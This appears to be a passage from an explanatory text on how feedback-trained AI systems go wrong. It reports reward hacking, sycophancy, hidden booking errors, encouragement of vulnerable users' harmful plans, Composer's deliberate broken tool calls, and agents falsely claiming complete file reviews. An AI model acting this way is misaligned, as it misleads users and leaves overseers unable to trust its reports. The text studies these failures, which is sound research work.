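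Amplification can improve some measures. Under beam search, the model's share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, moving further below the 23% rate for human completions.

Taori and Hashimoto made beam search more stable by deliberately overfitting the model. They trained it for five times as long, so that it fitted its examples closely, and the final average number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and the share of five-word sequences in its completions that came from its training data rose from 11% to 25%. They leave open whether such a model would be useful.

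### Who decides what the system learns

Taori and Hashimoto put every model-labelled item into the training data. A system that learns from people's reactions is more selective, because someone's verdict determines which outputs become training examples. OpenAI's goblins could spread partly because nobody had filtered them out of the reused answers. Kongsilp's shopping assistant, which trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted, allows a comparison of selection methods.

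Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, most lasting from two weeks to a year, with models of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters (weights). Training changed only a small adapter, a set of extra weights loaded alongside the base model. Each night's training also replayed recent lessons. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the 50 held-out shopping tasks. The model scored about 13 before any training.

| Judge | Day 14 | Later |
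|---|---|---|
| The true score | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, without the user's reaction | 27 | Not continued |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| A separate reader that accepted polite thanks | 22.5 | Not continued |
| A stricter separate reader | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| None (no training) | 14 | Not continued |

The runs with the two readers used more lifelike simulated users than the runs where the model judged itself, so small differences between these rows mean little. Runs judged with the true score reached 62 or 63 with either kind of user.

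The assistant mostly learned to finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. When the true score was used to judge its attempts, it bought something in 99% of the tasks by day 14, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In runs that collapsed, it bought something in 4%. Learning from attempts without a purchase therefore taught the assistant to repeat the behavior that made it fail.

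### Models that judge themselves

When the assistant judged its own attempts, it learned quickly and then got worse. On day 7, the average score was 55 without the user's reaction and 45 with it. By day 14, every one of these runs scored lower than it had on day 7, a decline that a one-week experiment would have missed.

More time did not help. In five runs that lasted a year, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to near its starting level by day 14, and ended at 5. Kongsilp also tried three other adapter designs meant to protect what the assistant had already learned, but the score still fell during the second week. In the self-judged runs, between 17% and 47% of the lessons came from failed attempts, but Kongsilp found that this share was only weakly linked to their final scores. Wrong lessons are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

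Other methods and larger models show the same rise and fall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model when its answer to a question was consistent with its other answers to that question. At first, this worked about as well as training on correct answers, but the model could then learn to give consistent but wrong answers, which risked a collapse in performance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. After prolonged training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse.

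Using a different model as judge may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that wrong answers from a model trained against its own verdicts also fooled judges from other model families. A strict panel drawn from three families accepted 55% of them. A judge told to work the problem out again still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, the figure fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the other answer. Blind first review protects human reviewers in a similar way. Answering first only works if the judge can solve the problem, and the results come from tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming.

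### A judge that abstains when unsure

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate model that judged the user's reaction instead of the assistant's work. Its input included the request and what the user did and wrote next, but not the attempt or its result. The nightly training never changed this model's weights, so a decline in the assistant could not make it worse. It scored each reaction as 100, 80, 20 or 0, or marked it as unclear. A reaction also counted as unclear if the model's confidence in its answer was below a threshold. If the score was 100 or 80, the assistant learned from the attempt. A score of 20 or 0 led to another attempt, and the assistant learned nothing from an unclear reaction.

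Kongsilp set that threshold so that the reader would mistake at most 3% of negative reactions for approval, but the data used to set it contained few examples of people politely giving thanks for failed attempts. One version still accepted such thanks as approval, and three of five runs then collapsed. The reader gave one shopper's grateful farewell the top score with 92% confidence.

The stricter version first decided whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it mistook 6 of 589 give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 93 for the previous version. It also recognised 59% of users' plain acceptances, down from 70%. The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier failures and included almost the same farewell message as an example in the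 guide for labelling its training data.

Using a larger model to interpret reactions would not necessarily avoid these mistakes. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the training data, including some reactions the model had written itself. It mislabeled about half of its own sarcastic and politely unhappy remarks as approval.

### Few lessons and lopsided lessons

With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single abandoned attempt on the first night. The other four then dropped to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts.

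These runs had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true score was used to judge attempts. They learned from 10–13% of the assistant's good attempts, because users rarely gave a clear yes. The nightly training replayed the 150 most recent steps, or 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson would have stayed in the replay for about three weeks, compared with two or three days under the true score. So much repetition could narrow what the assistant does, but Kongsilp did not test this and leaves the cause open.

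A scarcity of lessons alone does not explain the fade well. In an earlier experiment with the plainer users, runs with at most seven lessons in two weeks mostly kept their gains until day 14, when Kongsilp ended them. As a next step, Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-score judge to two lessons a day to separate the effect of scarcity from that of the reader.

Correct lessons can also come disproportionately from one kind of task. Kongsilp ran a second set of simulations on τ²-bench, a test in which an assistant serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The assistant practised on airline and shop requests and learned only from conversations it had handled correctly. About three-quarters of these lessons concerned the airline, where small models succeed more often, although the shop had more than twice as many practice tasks.

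| Domain | Share solved on day 0 | Share solved on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% | 35% |
| Shop (practised) | 11% | 6% |
| Phone company (never practised) | 32% | 10% |

These figures are averages over three runs of the model with 1.7 billion parameters. The tests were small, and changes of less than about 10 points could be noise, so the only clear result is the fall in phone-company tasks. That fall occurred to some extent in all six runs judged by the true outcome, including three with the smaller model. A system that learns only from its successes gets the most practice in what it already does best, so its skills can become unbalanced even if the judge never makes a mistake.

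A model's outputs can also become less varied without a noticeable change in its average score. If they nearly stop varying, the model has little chance of discovering a better one. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a model in rounds to absorb new information. In one setting, the number of different outputs per 100 fell from 82 after the second round to 5 after the fourth, while accuracy rose only from 35.4% to 36.5%. In another setting, both variety and accuracy fell.

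### When users cannot see the outcome

The simulated shoppers always knew whether they had received the right product, but the customers in τ²-bench saw only the conversation because they had no access to the database containing the results. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights. The assistant did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said they needed nothing else. The reader gave this the top score with 99% confidence.

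The reader correctly understood that the customer was satisfied, but the customer was wrong about what had happened. Before any training, the reader accepted 34 of 292 conversations as successes, and 20 of those had failed. Once the assistant began to learn from such conversations, 80% of those accepted were failures. The model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. The smaller model fell from 21% to 15%, perhaps because it learned from fewer conversations.

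Learning from true outcomes was not clearly better here either. The larger model fell from 23% to 13% when it learned only from successes, and with three runs per condition, the difference between 13% and 4% could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where all three runs that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%, while those that learned from thanks averaged 2%.

The billing chatbot's customers are often in the same position. A customer can tell at once that a reply is rude or avoids the question, but may not know for weeks whether the chatbot cancelled a subscription. Kongsilp therefore recommends trusting a verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes elsewhere. Later events, such as a returned product or a second request to cancel, could provide some of these outcomes, but only after a delay.

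### How far failed lessons explain the collapses

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, Kongsilp found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of lessons that came from failed attempts and the score on day 14. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that every run with a larger share of these lessons ended with a lower score. The result suggests that wrong lessons determine how a run ends, but two features of the data exaggerate the relationship.

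Part of the correlation comes from pooling different judges. None of the 25 runs judged by the true score had failed lessons, and all of them ended between 60 and 63. Across the other 72 runs, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular. An assistant that has stopped buying anything produces only failures, so every attempt the judge then accepts adds another failed lesson. A collapse from any cause would therefore raise the share of failures afterwards.

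The first night provides better evidence, because every run began with about the same skill and the lessons came before the collapse. Of the runs with a separate reader, six of the seven that learned from a failure that night collapsed, compared with none of the other thirteen. If the first night made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. An effect is also plausible because these runs had only 0 to 6 lessons that night, so one failure could make up most of the training. Early balls had a similar influence in the policing urn.

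Even this comparison is not a controlled experiment. Five of the six collapses happened with the reader that accepted polite thanks, and the 20 runs also differed in how the users behaved and how the nightly training weighted each lesson. An experimenter could isolate the effect by starting with a set of identical runs and inserting a failed attempt on the first night in a randomly chosen half.

The study has other limits. Kongsilp, the only author, designed the simulated shoppers, who gave up, politely or otherwise, after half of the attempts that ended without a purchase. Real customers may be blunter, or may not reply at all. Most conditions had three to five runs, so one collapse could change an average considerably. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis and repeat the runs with different users. Larger models may judge their own work better. A commercial chatbot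 that learns from thousands of reports at a time would be less exposed to one bad lesson, but no less exposed to a mistake that its judge makes consistently.

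## When a system learns to avoid complaints

A company might reward its billing chatbot for drawing fewer error reports, hoping it will make fewer errors. But the report rate is e × s × n × f, so halving the error rate (e) earns the chatbot the same extra reward as halving the chance that people inspect an error (s), notice it (n) or report it (f).

### Fewer reports without fewer errors

Suppose the chatbot's answers vary in style. The table shows what 10,000 answers in each style would lead to.

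| Style of answer | e | s | n | f | Errors | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 5% | 10% | 60% | 80% | 500 | 24 |
| Checks the contract more carefully | 4% | 10% | 60% | 80% | 400 | 19 |
| Apologises warmly, with less attention to the figures | 6% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 600 | 18 |
| Explains every figure confidently | 5% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 500 | 16 |
| States the total without listing the charges | 5% | 5% | 60% | 80% | 500 | 12 |

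Careful checking is the only one of the four changes that reduces errors, but it receives the lowest reward. Leaving out the charges receives the highest reward because fewer customers can check the total. These numbers are invented, and careful checking could receive the highest reward in a real system, but basing the reward on reports does not guarantee that.

None of this requires any intention to deceive, because the update depends only on the size of the reward, not on the reason for it. Evasive styles can also be easier to learn than accuracy. Training can reinforce only the answers that the chatbot gives, and it already gives some warm answers and some confident ones. If it cannot look up the contract, it may never state the correct late fee.

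Reward hacking is raising a reward signal without doing what the developer wanted the signal to measure. When people supply the reward, one common form is sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. A reward that counts thumbs-up ratings encourages sycophancy directly, since flattery can earn one even from a customer who had nothing to complain about.

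### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. These included changes to how the model used memory and newer data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

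OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the result depends on their relative weights. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower overall. If each signal has half the weight, it scores 0.05 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery even though the main signal still scores it lower.

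The update generally scored well on OpenAI's prepared test sets before release. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

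The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had been trained to improve. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the test for the same reason it had done well in training.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

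OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company did not report training the same update without the ratings, so the case does not establish how much of the sycophancy they caused. It does show that a model can do well on several measurements and still have a problem that the public notices within days.

### Do people prefer an agreeable assistant?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared people's ratings of more and less agreeable assistants. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one told it to be mildly sycophantic, and one told it to be strongly sycophantic. A baseline had no such instruction. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and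 the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these assistants. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The final emails were about equally good with every version. A company that trained on such ratings would push its model away from the version that held up best under pressure.

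However, the sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline. Ratings may therefore discourage disagreement without rewarding more flattery, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable. The accuracy figures also come from a separate test, so participants were not rating the assistant on the questions used to measure its accuracy.

Confirmation can also make people worse at noticing that something is wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers over three rounds. Those who received feedback confirming their guess became 9.5 points more confident on average, while those whose feedback contradicted it became 20.6 points less confident. Even people who never found the rule gained 10.5 points of confidence from confirming feedback. They would have had little reason to complain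 because they did not know they had failed.

### Broken tool calls in Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how customers react to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Customers can therefore receive several new versions in one day.

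Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor removed any example with an invalid tool call from the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never received a negative reward.

A small calculation shows why this happened on hard tasks. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1 and a discarded broken call 0. If Composer would complete a task 30% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call is the better choice. At 90%, an attempt earns +0.8 on average, so a broken call is worse. As training makes penalised attempts less probable, other outputs, including broken calls, become more probable. Discarding the broken calls had reduced the report rate s to zero for these failures, at least for the purposes of training. Cursor fixed the problem by including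 broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not simply penalise questions. But because of a flaw in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring that rate and altered the reward to stabilise it.

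Cursor reports that its A/B tests of Composer 1.5 improved three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

The shorter delay is easy to interpret, but the other two changes are not. Dissatisfied follow-ups are a kind of error report, so they can become rarer even if errors do not. The share of edits that stay can rise if the assistant avoids difficult ones. Suppose it makes 80 easy edits, of which 76 stay, and 20 risky ones, of which 10 stay. Overall, 86% stay. If it replaces half of the risky edits with questions, 81 of the remaining 90 stay, which is 90%, even though it is no better at editing. Jackson and colleagues do not claim that this explains their gains, and they had a fix for the excessive questions, but it cannot be ruled out from the figures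 alone.

### Why Meta stopped rewarding reactions directly

Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are meant to entertain people and keep them company, so there is often no correct answer to compare a reply with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The main goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much those users interacted with them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests.

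The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. The researchers also trained smaller models to predict how users would react to a reply, for example whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these predictions unsafe to use as direct rewards:

- Users often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question but a thumbs-up to the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
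- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The model learned to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the problem in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
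- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the prediction too much, so a reply could get credit or blame for what came before it.

Neither Meta's ratings nor Cursor's reward measured whether a clarifying question was useful. Meta's ratings were biased towards long answers and gave such questions too little credit, while Cursor's reward gave them too much and encouraged Composer's habit of asking them.

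The twelfth version, V12, was a clear failure. Nie and colleagues track how often their reward models score a new version's replies higher than the previous version's. On ordinary users' conversations, V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, while successful versions usually won between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, it won only 43.7%. When Meta tried V12 on real users, how regularly they used it hardly changed, but how much they used it fell by 2.9%. V12 also used emojis much more often.

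The researchers concluded that V12 had overfitted the reward model by learning to write replies that the reward model scored too highly. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that a version may have overfitted. Rewards may not have been the only cause of the emojis. In a separate experiment, emojis became more common during training even when the reward model could not see them, because the model being trained was copying them from earlier turns in the conversation.

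After V12, Meta used the predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies. The model writes several replies to the same message, and the company adds the highest-ranked one to the examples for supervised learning. This limits how far a bias can spread in one round, but the bias can still grow over several rounds. Suppose 1% of replies flatter the user and the ranking always puts flattering replies first. If the model writes eight replies to each message, at least one is flattering in 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of cases, so at most 7.7% of the chosen replies can be flattering. If the next version flatters that often and the company repeats the procedure, the limit rises to about 47%. Other training data would slow this growth.

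Meta could detect V12's failure because its A/B tests measured something other than the reward model's score. The same tests would probably miss flattery that makes people use the product more.

### A theory of reviewers who see only part of the work

All three companies relied on people who saw only part of the system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards in that situation. In its model, a reviewer compares two records of the system's work, estimates the value of each outcome, and usually prefers the record that looks better. If d is the difference between the two estimates, the chance of preferring the better-looking record is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where a larger β means more consistent choices. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover these estimates up to a constant. A system trained on that reward model learns to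 produce work that looks valuable, whatever its true value.

Let J be the average true value of a system's work and J_obs the average value it appears to have. The reviewer overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, counting zero where there is none, then:

**J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻**

Suppose training produces the system with the highest J_obs, but a different system has the highest J. The trained system looks better than the best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. By the formula, its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a system deceptively inflating if it looks better than the best system and has a higher E⁺. They call it overjustifying if it is worse than the best system and has a lower E⁻, because it has spent too much effort proving its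 worth. They prove that a system with the highest J_obs but not the highest J must be at least one of these, assuming that the same events always produce the same record.

Suppose the billing chatbot tries to cancel subscriptions, and half of its attempts fail. The cancellation software logs a message only when an attempt fails. A successful cancellation is worth 10 points, a failure that the customer hears about is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the customer keeps paying. The chatbot can leave the log as it is, suppress the error messages, or write a detailed log that proves what happened, with 1 point deducted for the reader's time.

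The reviewer sees only the log and has to guess whether an empty one means success. A trusting reviewer puts the probability of success at 80% and so values an empty log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. A sceptical reviewer puts it at 20% and values the same log at −2 points.

| Behaviour | True average value | As the trusting reviewer sees it | As the sceptical reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
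| Leaves the short log as it is | 5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Suppresses error messages | 2.5 | 7 | −2 |
| Writes a detailed log | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The trusting reviewer's feedback teaches the chatbot to hide its failures (deceptive inflation), while the sceptical reviewer's feedback teaches it to write needlessly long logs (overjustification). Leaving the short log alone is the best behaviour, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust. It appears to be worth half as much as an empty log, because half of its logs are empty and the rest show a failure worth 0. Suppressing every error therefore looks better when the reviewer values empty logs highly, and writing the detailed log looks better when they don't.

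If reviewers discovered that the chatbot suppresses errors, they would know that half of the empty logs hide a failure. They would then value an empty log at 2.5 points, so training would switch to detailed logs. The reviewers' greater scepticism would help customers in this case, but it would not lead to the best behaviour.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory with simulated reviewers on similar toy problems about installing software. The system switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. They then gave the learning algorithm a correct description of what the reviewers believed, and it found the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary training had missed it. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information to work out what the reviewers wanted. A real developer would first have to find out what reviewers infer from an empty log,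 which may differ between people.

### An experiment with human evaluators, and a challenge to it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes errors harder for people to find. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained two versions of the story model, using a reward model based on general chat preferences for one and on judgements of such arguments for the other. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

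The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to check the results. The readers had three minutes per answer and could look at the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but the evaluators approved more of the outputs.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
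|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had to inspect every output and give a verdict, so these changes mainly reflect n. With the task-specific reward, they noticed 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after. They put in at least as much effort with the trained models. The story model had learned to make more consistent arguments and invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests.

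Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received the question and the argument but no part of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

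The critics repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model and let both it and the reward model read the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. When they cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. According to the critics, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often lack it too. Their paper had not mentioned this.

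The challenge greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on paid evaluators' preferences makes models misleading. However, it covers the training in only one of the three settings, and the critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way. Together, the two studies fit the theory of partial observation, since training improved the answers when the reward model could check the facts and improved the arguments when it could not. Many of the billing chatbot's customers cannot check the facts either, like the reward model that was not given the story.

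### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

Users differ in what they reward, and a chatbot that knows something about them can adapt. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Only some users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, and the researchers call these users gameable.

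Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from character descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that particular clue. The average complaint rate would not reveal this harm, because the harmed users were satisfied and the other 98% had no reason to complain.

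In another setting, an assistant tried to book a trip, and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned a less obvious way to avoid complaints: talking users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

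Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did raise the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so they seemed to have improved more than they had. When only 2% of users were gameable, even a model trained without these examples scored the same on these tests as before training.

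No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose simulated users whose ratings would reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, but they don't measure how common the problem is. Later cases in production are better evidence that user feedback can shift a real system in unwanted directions. Even Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also led the experiments with simulated users, accept that this has happened in practice. None of the three companies has described anything like the targeting of vulnerable users, and the ChatGPT update affected users broadly enough that the public noticed.

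### Does reward hacking expose itself?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a system trained on live feedback has more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real customers object when their code doesn't work. Each attempt at reward hacking therefore becomes, in effect, a bug report that helps Cursor improve its training.

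This argument is a good one when customers can see the failure. A programmer whose assistant makes a broken tool call or keeps asking questions can tell that the work isn't done. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days after its general release. A short training cycle also lets a company correct such failures quickly.

But Cursor's argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. The reward did not do so in the case of the excessive questions, which Cursor says it caught through monitoring, not complaints. In OpenAI's A/B test, users' reactions supported the release of the sycophantic model. People can report a bug only if they recognise it, and those who became more confident in a wrong rule did not recognise the error.

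Some failures are also invisible at first. Customers usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but a subtle security flaw may take weeks to cause trouble. A company that released a new version every five hours would release 67 in two weeks. Meanwhile, the flawed edit would count as a success because it had stayed in the code, and training would make similar edits more likely.

Cursor expects its assistants to take on longer tasks and to hear from customers less often. Jackson and colleagues hope that the feedback they do get will be clearer, because customers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help when the result is easy to check, such as whether a button works, but it will help less when the customer has to rely on the assistant's account of hours of work that nobody watched.

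## The system's own reports as evidence about it

When an assistant works alone for longer, people depend more on its self-report, which is its own account of what it did. A self-report may be a summary, a log entry or just the word "done". Companies can use it to decide what to check, to label training data, or to provide input to another AI system. In each case, the system supplies part of the evidence about its own errors.

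### How a self-report becomes data

Suppose the billing company asks its chatbot to check 40 contracts overnight and correct any wrong late fees. The morning summary lists three corrected contracts, and a reviewer opens those three and finds no errors. If the chatbot never opened 15 of the others, the summary gives the reviewer no reason to look at them, so the chance of inspection (s) for an error in those 15 is close to zero.

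The chatbot also writes "40 contracts reviewed, done" to a log, and the company's software records the job as a success. Engineers may later count these recorded successes to compare two versions of the chatbot, or use the jobs as training examples. In effect, the system has labelled its own work. Kongsilp's shopping assistant learned more directly from its own judgments, and improved for a week before it got worse.

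Other AI systems may also rely on the log. An agent that takes over the next day may skip the 40 contracts, and a language model that grades the job may read only the summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false claim may never be rechecked once it has passed review, because whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the steps behind it.

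### Measured success can rise while true success falls

Suppose an agent completes a share t of its tasks and reports all of these as successes. It also reports a share c of its failures as successes. A company that relies on these reports then measures:

**measured success = t + (1 − t) × c**

The table compares three invented versions of the same agent.

| Version | True success (t) | Failures reported as success (c) | Measured success | Failures the company hears about | False successes among all reported ones |
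|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 60% | 88% | 12% | 20% |
| Candidate A | 65% | 80% | 93% | 7% | 30% |
| Candidate B | 75% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 6% |

Candidate A completes fewer tasks than the current version, but its measured success is 5 points higher. Candidate B completes the most tasks but has the lowest measured success, because it reports most of its failures. A company that chose by measured success would release A and reject B.

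The choice also affects the next round of training. If the company trained on every task that the agent reported as a success, 30% of the examples from A would be failures, compared with 6% from B. Engineers would also have fewer known failures to learn from with A than with B, even though A fails more often.

As with a count of complaints, the measured figure alone does not show what has changed. An agent that succeeded 88% of the time and admitted every failure would also have a measured success rate of 88%. Some AI laboratories use their own models to rate the laboratories' progress, and if those models rely on other models' reports, the ratings could rise for the same reason.

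### Reviews that leave files unread

Overclaiming means reporting work or success that the system's own records contradict. An agent that says it has read a file it never opened is overclaiming, regardless of its intention or the quality of its other work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that measures overclaiming on tasks an agent could complete.

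The researchers gave 12 models five sets of files to review. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers asked each model to describe how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to hide anything. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

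A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that met it for every file had covered less than half of the lines. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of all runs.

Smyth and colleagues classed 80.4% of these incomplete reviews as misleading. In 52.8%, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose the gap. If a company had logged every review as complete unless the agent reported a gap, it would have recorded 87% as complete, when only 32% were.

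The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read something from every file. The false claim did not cause the misses. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when it had not.

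Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to find. Readers could therefore treat an admission as a warning that someone still had to check the rest, but not as a sign of thorough work.

Delegation improved coverage more than honesty. In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a task and report back. Requiring them increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. The main agent bases its summary partly on its subagents' self-reports, and according to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass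 on subagents' claims without verifying them.

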